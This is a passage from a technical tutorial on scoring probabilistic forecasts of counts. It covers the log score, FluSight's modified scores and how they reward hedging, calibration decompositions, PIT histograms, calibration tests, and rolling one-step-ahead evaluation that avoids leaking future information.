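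The main objection is that a local score does not measure how far the forecast was from the outcome. Suppose the count is 10. One forecast gave 9 and 11 a probability of 0.475 each, and another gave the same probabilities to 0 and 20. Both gave 10 a probability of 0.05, so both have a log score of 3.00, but most users would consider the first forecast much better. Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's position open to debate and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that are sensitive to distance.

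The ranked probability score is one of these. For each threshold k, it takes the forecast probability of a count of at most k, subtracts 1 if the observed count was at most k and 0 otherwise, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares over all thresholds. The first forecast scores 0.45 and the second 4.51. This score is also proper, so a user can give credit for near misses without giving up propriety.

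The objection is weaker over a long series than for a single count. If the true distribution is concentrated between 9 and 11, a 9 or an 11 will soon occur, and the second forecast gave both a probability of 0. Poisson and negative binomial probabilities also change gradually from one count to the next, so a model that gives high probabilities to the neighbours of the observed count usually gives that count a fairly high probability too. But two models with the same mean log score may not be equally useful if the cost of an error depends on its size, as it does for someone ordering stock.

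### What a floor does

Organisers of forecasting contests have modified the log score to make it more forgiving. The best-known case is FluSight, a series of influenza forecasting contests run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits that were for influenza-like illness, up to four weeks ahead. They also forecast the week the season would begin and the timing and height of its peak. They divided their probability among fixed bins, such as weeks of the season or steps of 0.1 percentage points, so the log score works as it does for counts. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* reports that the organisers adopted the log score for the 2014–15 season and modified it before the following season.

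One modification set a floor of −10 on the score, equivalent to capping the penalty at 10, so that a single probability of 0 could not make a team's average infinite. But once the penalty for an outcome reaches the cap, a forecaster can improve her expected score by giving that outcome a probability of 0 and moving the probability to other outcomes.

The effect is easy to see with a much lower cap, such as 2. The true distribution in the example still has an expected score of 1.030, because none of its three penalties reaches 2. A forecaster who gives the count 2 zero probability and rescales the other probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375 has a lower expected score, 0.929.

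With a cap of 10, dropping any single outcome whose probability is below about e⁻⁹, or 0.00012, improves the expected score. The improvement is at most 0.00005 per outcome, which is negligible unless there are many such outcomes. The cap matters more for series with large counts, where even a good forecast gives each count a small probability. Roughly normal forecasts with a standard deviation above about 8,800 give every count a probability below e⁻¹⁰, so they would all score 10 whatever the outcome.

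CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* gives a score of −10 to forecasts that assigned the outcome a probability of 0, but does not mention other very low scores. Read literally, this rule gives a probability of 0.00001 a score of −11.5, worse than the score for a probability of 0. Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021) raised every score below −10 to −10 in *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, which removes this oddity but does not make the score proper.

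### Credit for neighbouring bins

The other FluSight modification gave credit for near misses by adding the probabilities of the correct bin and its neighbours before taking the logarithm. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes a sum over three bins for the 2015–16 season. In the CDC's example, a team assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to the season starting in weeks 44, 45 and 46. If it starts in week 45, the score is log 0.6 = −0.51 instead of log 0.3 = −1.20. The organisers later widened the window for the percentage of visits to five bins on each side, and kept one week on each side for timing.

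*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows why this score is not proper. Suppose a forecast is blurred by replacing each probability with the average over its window of 2d + 1 bins, where d is the number of neighbours on each side. Apart from a constant, the multibin score of the forecast is the ordinary log score of the blurred version. Because the log score is proper, the forecaster gets the best expected score when the blurred version matches her belief as closely as possible. She therefore has an incentive to submit a forecast that is sharper than her belief, since the scoring will blur it.

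If the score includes one neighbour on each side, a forecaster who claims to be certain of a 1 in the three-count example gets a perfect score whatever happens, although the true probability of a 1 is only 0.3. Bracher worked out the forecasts with the best expected score for four beliefs about the peak week of a season. The table gives his expected scores with the sign changed, so that they are penalties.

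| Belief about successive weeks | Best report | Expected penalty for reporting the belief | Expected penalty for the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.270 | 0 |
| 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0 | 0.447 | 0.375 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | 0.637 | 0.462 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025 | 0, 0.91, 0, 0.09, 0 | 0.417 | 0.256 |

In the third case, the forecaster's best report gives zero probability to the week she considers most likely. In the fourth, her best report gives a probability close to 1 to a week that she believes has a probability of 0.2.

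Bracher then tried the strategy on real forecasts that a strong team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the whole United States in 2016/17. He treated each submitted distribution as the team's belief, calculated the best report and scored it against what happened. The average penalty fell from 0.30 to 0.19 for forecasts one week ahead, and by 0.03 to 0.07 for the other six targets. Many of the altered forecasts were useless to a health official. Those for one week ahead, for example, consisted of separate spikes with gaps between them.

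He strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. But he worried that teams could hedge without knowing it, because they often tune their models to the contest's score. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* avoided some of this risk by using the ordinary log score to choose the weights for combining its models.

Supporters of the modified score argued that it measured accuracy at a level that matters to health officials, and that later corrections to the surveillance data hardly affected it. Merging bins in advance is a safer way to ignore small differences. If an organiser fixes ranges such as 1 to 5 and 6 to 10 before seeing the data, the log score of the range that occurs is still proper, although it cannot distinguish forecasts that differ only in how they divide probability within a range. The FluSight windows, by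 contrast, moved with the outcome and overlapped, so a forecaster could get credit for the same probability under several outcomes.

In their reply to Bracher's criticism, Reich and colleagues discussed how useful different scoring rules are for public health. Turtle and colleagues write that this exchange led the CDC to count only the probability of the observed bin from the 2019–20 season. The floor of −10 stayed in place, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. For 2021–22 and 2022–23, when teams forecast weekly hospital admissions instead, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) used the weighted interval score, which evaluates a set of prediction intervals and takes into account how far the forecast was from the observed value.

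## What the score says about calibration and sharpness

Propriety concerns the forecast of a single count, but users also want forecasts to be calibrated and sharp over a whole series. Calibration is the statistical agreement between the forecast probabilities and the observed counts, so events with a forecast probability of 0.2 should occur about a fifth of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the observed counts. The mean log score depends on both calibration and sharpness.

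Suppose the rate of some event each month is either 2 or 6, with equal chance, and the count follows a Poisson distribution with that rate. Four forecasters predict the count:

- The ideal forecaster knows the month's rate and forecasts a Poisson distribution with that mean.
- The mixture forecaster does not know the rate and always forecasts the half-and-half mixture of the two Poisson distributions.
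- The biased forecaster knows the rate but adds 0.5 to it, so her forecasts have a mean of 2.5 or 6.5.
- The narrow forecaster knows only the average rate and always forecasts a Poisson distribution with mean 4.

### Correcting a forecast to match the outcomes

Take all the periods in which a forecaster issues the same distribution P, and let C be the distribution that the counts follow in those periods. If C equals P for every forecast she issues, her forecasts are auto-calibrated, the strictest standard of calibration in Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*. The expected log score in those periods is

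H(C) + D(C, P),

where H is the entropy and D(C, P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from C to P. Forecasting C instead would remove the divergence. Replacing a forecast by the true frequencies of the outcomes given that forecast therefore never worsens the expected score, and it improves the score whenever C and P differ. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, state the result for all proper scores. They add that no other correction based on the forecast alone has a better expected score.

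When the biased forecaster announces a mean of 2.5, the counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and the divergence is 0.054. When she announces 6.5, the divergence is 0.020. The correction would therefore improve her expected score by 0.037 per forecast. The mixture forecaster would gain nothing, because the counts already follow the distribution she announces.

In practice, an analyst has to estimate C. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn that estimating it on the data used to fit the model can make calibration look too good. A count model may also never forecast exactly the same distribution twice, so there may be no group of identical forecasts to compare with their outcomes. According to Resin and colleagues, auto-calibration is hard to check except for yes-or-no events.

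### Uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration

The entropy H(C) also has two parts. Let M be the overall distribution of the counts, across all periods. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits into three terms, which for the log score are

expected log score = H(M) − average of D(C, M) + average of D(C, P).

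- **Uncertainty**, H(M), is the expected score of someone who always forecasts the overall distribution. It is the same for every model of the series.
- **Resolution**, the average of D(C, M), measures how much the distribution of the counts varies with the forecast. It is 0 for a forecaster who always says the same thing.
- **Miscalibration**, the average of D(C, P), measures how far the forecasts are from the distributions that the counts follow when she issues them. Bröcker calls it the reliability term, although a high value means low reliability.

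| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2.354 | 0.352 | 0 | 2.002 |
| Mixture | 2.354 | 0 | 0 | 2.354 |
| Biased | 2.354 | 0.352 | 0.037 | 2.039 |
| Narrow | 2.354 | 0 | 0.171 | 2.525 |

The mixture forecaster is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.35 per forecast worse than the ideal forecaster, while the biased forecaster is miscalibrated and scores only 0.04 worse. Knowing whether the month is quiet or busy matters far more here than getting the rates exactly right. The biased forecaster would have to add about 1.75 to each rate before her score was as bad as the mixture forecaster's. Bröcker points out that in general a better-informed forecaster can score worse if she is miscalibrated enough, so knowing which forecaster has more information is not enough to rank them.

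For a calibrated forecaster, C equals P, so her expected log score is the average entropy of her forecasts. Among calibrated forecasters, the one with the lowest average entropy therefore has the best expected score. If we measure sharpness by entropy, this agrees with the goal that Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), which is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Without calibration, a sharper forecast can score worse. The narrow forecaster's distribution, with an entropy of 2.09, is sharper than the mixture but scores worse by 0.17, because its variance is 4 while the variance of the counts is 8.

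Bröcker derived the decomposition for a finite number of outcomes and left out problems that depend explicitly on time, such as seasonal ones. The algebra also works for counts without an upper limit if the terms are finite. But if the counts are seasonal and M pools the whole year, a model that uses only the calendar already has some resolution, so high resolution need not come from information in recent counts.

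### Four forecasters with flat histograms

Analysts cannot observe C, so they usually check a weaker form of calibration. For a continuous quantity, they calculate the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the observed one. If the forecasts are correct, the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of its values over many periods should be flat.

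Gneiting and colleagues showed by simulation that a flat histogram can prove little. In each of 10,000 cases, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. They compared four forecasters, one named after the meteorologist Hamill, who had devised a similar example.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Mean log score |
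|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Mean μ, variance 1 | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | Mean 0, variance 2, in every case | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of the ideal forecast and a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | At random: mean 0.5 too high, mean 0.5 too low, or correct mean with variance 1.69 | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

All four histograms were essentially flat, and all four sets of intervals had close to the right coverage. The ideal forecaster still had clearly the best mean log score, which here uses densities because the outcomes are continuous.

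The climatological forecaster resembles the mixture forecaster in the count example. She is calibrated but ignores μ, which in theory worsens her mean log score by ½ log 2, or about 0.35. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster get individual cases wrong, but their errors almost cancel when pooled in the histogram. Comparing the average forecast distribution with the distribution of all the outcomes reveals the problem, because these two forecasters' average forecasts are too spread out. The climatological forecaster passes both checks.

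*Evaluating Density Forecasts* replies that the example is unrealistic for time series in some respects, and so is a weak basis for calling the existing checks inadequate. Gneiting and colleagues drew each μ independently, whereas conditions in a real series usually persist. If the rate in the count example stayed at 6 for several months and then fell to 2, the mixture forecaster would see a run of high PIT values followed by a run of low ones. The histogram would stay flat, but a check for correlation between successive PIT values would reveal the problem. Gneiting and colleagues note that forecasters of time series already use such checks alongside the histogram.

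Correlation checks do not remove the whole difficulty, because a flat histogram can also hide miscalibration. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, give an example with three ordered outcomes. A forecaster issues three different forecasts equally often:

| Forecast probabilities | True probabilities given that forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
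| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

Every forecast is wrong, yet the PIT for discrete outcomes is exactly uniform and the average forecast probabilities match the overall frequencies. The log score still reflects the error, since correcting the forecasts would improve the expected score by 0.128, the miscalibration term.

### Histograms for counts

The ordinary PIT does not work for counts because it is not uniform even when the forecast is perfect. For a Poisson distribution with mean 2, the cumulative probabilities at 0, 1 and 2 are 0.135, 0.406 and 0.677. The PIT can take only these values and the later cumulative probabilities, so it is never below 0.135 or between 0.135 and 0.406. *Assessment of Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes Using Quasi-Empirical Residual Distribution Functions* (2019) shows the effect in data simulated from a Poisson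 regression, where the PIT values are far from uniform even under the true model.

One remedy is to draw a random point between the cumulative probability just below the observed count and the one at the count. For an observed 3 under this forecast, the point would lie between 0.677 and 0.857. These random points are uniform if the forecast is correct, but two analysts with the same data and forecasts will get slightly different histograms. Czado and colleagues removed the randomness by spreading each observation over its whole interval:

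1. For each forecast, calculate a, the probability of a count below the observed one, and b, the probability of a count up to and including it. If the observed count is 0, a is 0.
2. Spread a weight of 1 evenly between a and b. The share of the weight below a point u is then 0 if u is below a, (u − a)/(b − a) if u is between a and b, and 1 if u is above b.
3. Average these shares over all the forecasts, for every u that separates two bins of the histogram.
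4. Subtract the average at the lower edge of each bin from the average at its upper edge. With ten equal bins, calibrated forecasts should give each bin about 0.1.

In the example, the count of 3 adds 0.13 to the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.55 to the next bin and 0.32 to the one after that. The R package scoringutils offers both the random and nonrandom versions, and its help page, *Probability integral transformation for counts*, recommends the nonrandom one by default. The page's formula for the random version has a misprint, because it starts from b instead of a, which could give values above 1.

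The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. It is U-shaped when the forecasts are too narrow, because too many counts fall in their tails, and has a hump when they are too wide, because the counts cluster near the middle. A slope indicates bias, with the histogram falling from left to right when the forecasts are too high and rising when they are too low.

A simulation by Czado and colleagues, reproduced on RDocumentation, illustrates the first two faults. They drew 200 counts from a negative binomial distribution with mean 5 and size 2, and compared three forecasts that all had the correct mean. The table gives the long-run values for this set-up.

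| Forecast | Variance | Weight in the lowest tenth | Weight in the highest tenth | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 5 | 28.7% | 19.7% | 3.20 |
| Negative binomial, size 2 (the truth) | 17.5 | 10% | 10% | 2.64 |
| Negative binomial, size 1 | 30 | 4.9% | 6.6% | 2.70 |

The Poisson histogram is U-shaped but lopsided because the true distribution is skewed. The loss in score is 0.56 for the forecast that is too narrow but only 0.06 for the one that is too wide, so a small difference in score can accompany a clearly visible hump in the histogram.

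Even calibrated forecasts produce an uneven histogram when the held-out part has few observations. With 100 forecasts and ten bins, the random version puts 10 values in each bin on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The version without randomness usually varies less because it spreads each count over its interval. *Probability Integral Transform Based Model Assessment Procedure*, the help page of an R function for count series, describes approximate confidence limits for the bins, based on a chi-square test of uniformity.

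In 2024, Yang proposed a check for counts called the double PIT. The analyst keeps the uneven values of the ordinary PIT, calculates how they would be distributed if every forecast were correct, and compares this with their actual distribution. Resin and colleagues prove that passing either this check or the usual one does not guarantee passing the other. They give one example that passes only the usual check and another that passes only Yang's, so using both gives better protection.

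### Testing calibration with the score itself

The log score can also provide a formal test of calibration. If the counts came from the forecast distributions, the forecasts alone would determine the expected value and variance of each score. Wei and Held (2014) used this idea to test forecasts of counts. Their statistic is the observed mean score minus its expected value under calibration, divided by its standard deviation under calibration. Spiegelhalter had earlier proposed the same kind of test for yes-or-no events, and calzone's *Spiegelhalter’s Z-test* describes it for the Brier score.

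If the narrow forecaster's Poisson distribution with mean 4 were correct, her expected score would be 2.09, with a standard deviation of about 0.68 for a single forecast. Her actual expected score is 2.53. Over 100 forecasts, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.068, so the difference would typically be about 6.5 standard deviations, and the test would almost certainly detect the problem.

The same test would probably miss the biased forecaster. Her announced means are too high, which also makes her Poisson forecasts wider. If those forecasts were calibrated, her expected score would be 2.09, but it is actually 2.04, which is better. Over 100 forecasts, the difference is only about 0.7 standard deviations. A mean score close to the value expected under calibration is therefore weak evidence of calibration, because errors in the mean and the spread can offset each other.

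surveillance's *Calibration Tests for Poisson or Negative Binomial Predictions* documents software for the test with three scores: the log score, the ranked probability score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only a forecast's mean and variance. The software accepts only Poisson and negative binomial forecasts, so it could not test the mixture forecaster. By default it uses a variant of the statistic that is recommended for low counts.

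The examples in the documentation also show how much the test result can depend on which parameter is wrong and which score is used. They simulate six negative binomial counts with means from 0.1 to 100 and size 0.1. With the correct means but a size of 1, the Dawid–Sebastiani version of the test gives a p-value of 0.00004. With the correct size but a mean of 1 for all six counts, it gives 0.70, and the ranked probability score version gives 0.13. Neither of these last two p-values is low enough to reject the forecasts, even though their means are wrong by a factor of up to 100, but six counts is a very small sample.

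*Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package surveillance* (2014) checks the calibration of one-week-ahead measles forecasts with both a test and a histogram, which it calls an informal alternative to the test. The histogram's shape can suggest how to change the model, although it doesn't give a single result as the test does.

### Equal scores, opposite faults

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, recommend scores for ranking forecasting methods but warn that they can hide important information, such as the direction of a bias. In the count example, a forecaster who subtracts 0.44 from each rate has a mean log score 0.037 worse than the ideal forecaster's, as does the forecaster who adds 0.5. An analyst could not tell from these scores which of the two forecasts too many events.

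Their histograms slope in opposite directions. In the long run, the forecaster who adds 0.5 has 14.7% of the weight in the lowest tenth and 5.8% in the highest, while the one who subtracts 0.44 has 6.9% and 15.9%. The two rank equally on mean log score, so the analyst needs the histograms to see that the first forecaster's rates should come down and the second's should go up.

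## How rolling one-step-ahead forecasting works

A mean log score measures forecasting ability only if no forecast uses information from after the time it was made. In rolling one-step-ahead forecasting, the analyst goes through the held-out part of the series one observation at a time and forecasts each count before adding it to the data. For a series of 240 monthly counts with the last 120 held out, the steps are:

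1. Using only the first 120 counts, decide which models to compare, including their lags, seasonal terms and other explanatory variables (covariates). Set t = 121.
2. Fit each model to counts 1 to t − 1.
3. Calculate each model's predictive distribution for count t.
4. Record each model's log score for count t.
5. Add count t to the data, increase t by 1 and return to step 2, until every held-out count has a score.
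6. Average the 120 scores of each model.

The analyst fits each model 120 times, starting with 120 counts and adding one each time until the last fit uses 239. The analyst tests a forecast against each held-out count and then includes that count in later fits, except for the last count, which is used only for testing.

In *Evaluating Probabilistic Ecological Forecasts*, Simonis, White and Ernest recommend moving the starting point forward like this because a single starting point can mislead, especially in a seasonal series. They used three models to forecast counts of desert pocket mice up to 12 samples ahead. Across 200 successive starting points, a model with a seasonal term had the best scores. From the starting point they had reserved for a final test, a model without the seasonal term did best, because its tendency to forecast too few mice happened to suit the next 12 counts.

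### An example with eight counts

A very short series shows the arithmetic. The counts are 2, 4, 3 and 3, followed by a held-out part of 5, 1, 4 and 10. Two models both use the average of all counts so far as their forecast mean μ. One puts a Poisson distribution around it and the other a geometric distribution, which is a negative binomial of size 1:

P(y) = [1 / (1 + μ)] · [μ / (1 + μ)]^y.

The first four counts average 3. At that mean, the Poisson probability of a 5 is e⁻³ × 3⁵ / 5! = 0.101, which gives a score of 2.29. The geometric probability is 1/4 × (3/4)⁵ = 0.059, which gives a score of 2.82. Adding the 5 to the data raises the average to 17/5 = 3.4, which becomes the forecast mean for the next count.

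| Held-out count | Forecast mean | Poisson log score | Geometric log score | Squared error of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2.29 | 2.82 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 5.76 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.78 | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.14 | 6.80 | 4.18 | 47.02 |
| Mean | | 3.26 | 2.82 | 14.45 |

The two models have the same squared error. The geometric distribution has the better mean log score, by 0.44, but only because of the count of 10, which had a probability of 0.015 under the geometric and 0.001 under the Poisson. Without that count, the Poisson would have the better mean score, 2.08 against 2.37 for the geometric. Four forecasts are far too few to choose a model.

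### Which past counts to use

The steps above use an expanding window. Two common alternatives are a moving window, where the analyst drops the oldest count whenever a new one arrives, and a fixed fit, where the analyst estimates the parameters only once. West and McCracken (1995) define all three schemes in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* and point out that a fixed fit still uses new data to make the forecasts. For example, if the forecast mean is c + b yₜ₋₁, c and b keep their first estimates but yₜ₋₁ is always the latest count.

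| Scheme | Counts used to fit the model for period 121 | Counts used to fit the model for period 240 | Number of fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 1 to 120 | 1 to 239 | 120 |
| Moving window of 120 | 1 to 120 | 120 to 239 | 120 |
| Fixed fit | 1 to 120 | 1 to 120 | 1 |

An expanding window makes sense if the parameters are stable, so that old counts are as informative as new ones. A moving window allows for gradual or sudden change. A fixed fit also requires stable parameters, and the first part of the series must be long enough to estimate them well. In the eight-count example, the choice hardly changes the Poisson model's score, which is 3.26 with the expanding window, 3.27 with a fixed mean of 3, and 3.27 with a moving window of four counts.

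An expanding window keeps old data, which bias the estimates if the parameters have changed, while a moving window discards old data, which makes the estimates noisier. *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts* (Clark and McCracken, 2004) analyses this trade-off for linear models and squared error. If the parameters do not change, the expanding window is always best on average. After a single change, the best window is shorter the larger the change is relative to the noise in the estimates. In the paper's simulations, the main practical difficulty was detecting and dating the change. The expanding window was often hard to improve on, and where improvement was possible, some mixture of the two approaches often achieved it.

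The same trade-off applies to the log score. When an analyst estimates a constant Poisson mean from n counts, estimation error worsens the expected score by about 1/(2n), which is 0.004 for 120 counts and 0.025 for 20. If the true mean is stable, using only the last 20 counts instead of all 120 therefore worsens the expected score by about 0.02 per forecast. But if the mean rose from 3 to 4 twenty periods ago, the average of all 120 counts would be about 3.17. Forecasts based on that average would score about 0.11 worse than forecasts based on the true mean, compared with 0.025 worse for the short window.

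Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, advises against relying on tests for parameter changes, which an analyst might use to choose the window, because changes in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for changes in its forecasting performance. She recommends measuring performance locally in time instead of relying on one average. For two count models, an analyst could do this by plotting a moving average of the difference between their scores over the held-out part.

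### Two meanings of "rolling"

Econometricians, including West and McCracken, use "rolling" for the moving window and "recursive" for the expanding one. In the R package surveillance, "rolling" means re-fitting to all the data up to each time point, so the window expands. Other forecasters use "rolling origin" for either kind of window, where the origin is the last observation available to the forecaster. A paper that reports "rolling forecasts" should therefore state which observations went into each fit.

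surveillance's *Predictive Model Assessment for hhh4 Models* documents two faster settings as well. "First" is a fixed fit, and "final" takes the parameters from a fit to the whole series. The documentation describes both as "no true one-step-ahead predictions". This is a little harsh on "first", which uses old parameter estimates but no future data. "Final" does use future data, and if the model was fitted to the whole series, its output is just the fitted values. In the measles example in *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package surveillance*, switching from "final" to "rolling" changed which model had the best score.

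### How future information leaks in

Even a small amount of future information can distort a comparison. If the analyst used the average of all eight counts in the example, which is 4, as the mean of every forecast, the Poisson model's score would improve from 3.26 to 2.84, because that average already includes the 10. The geometric model's score would improve only from 2.82 to 2.73, so the difference between the models would shrink from 0.44 to 0.11.

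Sometimes the software re-fits only most of a model. *Predictive Model Assessment for hhh4_lag Models* documents a function for models in which several past counts affect the forecast. By default, the function does not re-estimate the parameter that sets the weights of those counts. If that parameter came from a fit to the whole series, every forecast uses some information from counts that had not yet been observed at the time of the forecast.

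Choosing the form of the model can also leak information. An analyst who chooses the lags, covariates or seasonal terms by looking at the whole series has used the held-out counts, even if every later fit uses only earlier data. The R package HIDDA.forecasting includes an example that forecasts weekly influenza-like illness in Switzerland. The model uses the last three counts, the expected count 52 weeks earlier and a Christmas effect. The code first fits this model to the full series, then re-estimates its parameters for each forecast without changing its form. An analyst can expect Christmas to matter without seeing future data, but choosing three lags because they fitted the full series best would leak information from the held-out counts.

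One solution is to choose the model's form again in each training window. *Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks* (Filosi, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for weekly organ transplants using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. However, its published algorithm chooses the model once and forecasts from a single starting point.

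Their models also show how covariates can bring in information that was not available when a forecast would have been made. Some use the number of new COVID-19 cases in the same week as the transplants, which a forecaster would not have known a week earlier. All of them allow for a change in level at the start of 2020. That is reasonable for forecasts made after the pandemic began, but nobody forecasting in December 2019 would have included it.

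Leaks can also occur before any model is fitted, for instance when an analyst smooths the counts or standardizes a covariate using the whole series. The forecasting software macroforecast lets users choose which data each stage may use, such as the full data set or only the data available at the time of the forecast.

Counts may also be revised after they are first published. Reports of disease cases often arrive late, so last week's figure may be much higher a month from now. A realistic test therefore fits each model to the figures available when the forecast would have been made, not to the corrected ones. The analyst must also decide in advance which version of each count to score the forecasts against. Rossi, for example, compares inflation forecasts with the second revision of the official figure, using a data set that keeps the successive versions.

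Finally, an analyst may unintentionally tune a model on the held-out counts. In the eight-count example, a negative binomial of size 2 scores 2.76, better than the 2.82 for size 1. But before the 10 arrived, the variance of the counts was always below their mean, so maximum likelihood would have made the size infinite at every step. The negative binomial would then have been a Poisson distribution and scored 3.26. Choosing a size of 1 or 2 is legitimate only before seeing the held-out counts. To tune a setting from the data, the analyst can run a smaller rolling comparison inside each training window.

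### Why shuffled cross-validation answers another question

Ordinary cross-validation divides the observations at random into groups and predicts each group from all the others. Every observation is used for testing, which is useful when data are scarce, but most predictions then use later observations. If we leave out the 5 in the eight-count example, the later 10 raises the average of the other seven counts to 3.86. The Poisson score for the 5 improves from 2.29 to about 1.9, but no forecaster could have achieved this at the time.

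Shuffled cross-validation measures how well a model fills gaps in a series, which is usually easier than forecasting. In an INAR process where neighbouring counts have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear prediction from the past leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, while one that also uses the next count leaves 22%. A model that interpolates well can therefore score well in shuffled cross-validation even if it forecasts poorly.

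The problem is smaller if the analyst predicts each left-out count only from the counts before it, so that later data affect only the parameter estimates. This can work well if the series is stable. If conditions change, the estimates reflect conditions that arose after the predicted count, and the test does not show how well the model forecasts when conditions change. Simonis and colleagues think that holding out the end of the series matches the forecasting task most closely. They cite evidence that models chosen this way tend to forecast new data better than models chosen by cross-validation.

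### How often to re-fit

The time needed for re-fitting depends mostly on the model and the software. In the Swiss influenza example, re-fitting a model from the tscount package and making one forecast took about 3 seconds in HIDDA.forecasting, so all 213 forecasts took about 10.7 minutes. R-universe's *Forecasting Swiss ILI counts using surveillance::hhh4* reports that the same number of rolling forecasts took roughly 4 seconds in total with a different model and package. In the measles example, making the model more complex by adding random effects (district-specific terms) raised the time for a single fit from 0.1 to 4 seconds.

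By default, the surveillance package saves time by starting each search for the best parameters from the previous estimates, but this means the fits must run one after another. The user can instead save time by running the fits in parallel, with every search starting from the whole-series estimates. Those estimates use later data, but this does not affect the forecasts as long as every search reaches the true optimum, which does not depend on the starting point. The software reports whether all the fits converged.

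Choosing the form of the model again at every step takes much more computing. Filosi and colleagues fitted 108,040 candidate models to total transplants. Repeating that search for 120 forecasts would require about 13 million fits, or 15 months of computing on a single processor at 3 seconds per fit. There is some evidence that repeating the search is unnecessary. *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models* (Spiliotis and Petropoulos, 2023) compared updating schedules on large sets of monthly and daily series. Re-estimating some parameters without choosing the form again could be at least as accurate as a full update, with much less computing.

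*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) studied machine-learning models that are each fitted to thousands of sales series at once. It tested ten models on daily sales of 28,298 items and weekly sales of 15,053, with schedules ranging from regular re-fitting to no re-fitting for a year. Re-fitting monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%, and never re-fitting cut it by about 90%. On the daily data, the probabilistic forecasts became steadily less accurate as re-fitting became rarer, but by no more than about 6%. On the weekly data, they improved at first, then began to get worse when the interval between re-fits reached about four weeks. Forecasts of a single number lost less accuracy when re-fitting was infrequent.

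Zanotti found similar results in *The cost of ensembling* (2025) when he averaged the forecasts of several such models. On the daily data, the loss stayed within about 4% for combinations of the most accurate models. On the weekly data, re-fitting about every eight weeks gave the best accuracy. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that re-fitting less often did not make the forecasts less stable, and sometimes made them more stable.

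These results do not transfer directly to a single count series. Zanotti measured accuracy with the quantile loss, a proper score for selected quantiles, rather than the log score. He forecast up to 28 days or 13 weeks ahead, and both data sets had fairly stable demand. One new period also adds little to a model trained on thousands of series, but it lengthens a series of 120 counts by almost 1%.

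Even for a single series, re-fitting brings little benefit if the parameters are stable. Estimating a parameter from n counts worsens the expected log score by roughly 1/(2n). Over the 120 held-out forecasts, this loss is 0.0042 per forecast with a fixed fit and averages 0.0029 with an expanding window. A correct model with five parameters would therefore gain only about 0.006 per forecast from 119 extra fits. The stronger reason to re-fit is that the parameters may change. If re-fitting at every step takes too long, the analyst can re-fit once a year, say, and update only the past counts in between. The analyst should fix the schedule in advance and use the same one for all the models.

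### Forecasting further ahead

For a forecast h steps ahead, the analyst fits the model to counts 1 to t and scores its forecast for count t + h. The number of scores falls as the horizon grows. In *Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts*, Shang (2025) held out 20 years of Australian data and obtained 20 forecasts one year ahead, 19 two years ahead and only one 20 years ahead. With 120 held-out months, the same design gives 109 forecasts 12 months ahead. To score all 120 months at that horizon, the analyst would have to start earlier, with a model fitted to the first 109 counts.

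Recent counts also become less useful at longer horizons. In the earlier INAR model, with a survival probability of 0.5 and Poisson arrivals with mean 2, the forecast after a count of 10 has a mean of 7 one step ahead and 5.5 two steps ahead. Twelve steps ahead, it is almost exactly a Poisson distribution with mean 4, whatever the last count was. Two models that differ only in how they use the latest count may therefore have clearly different scores at one step and nearly equal scores at twelve.

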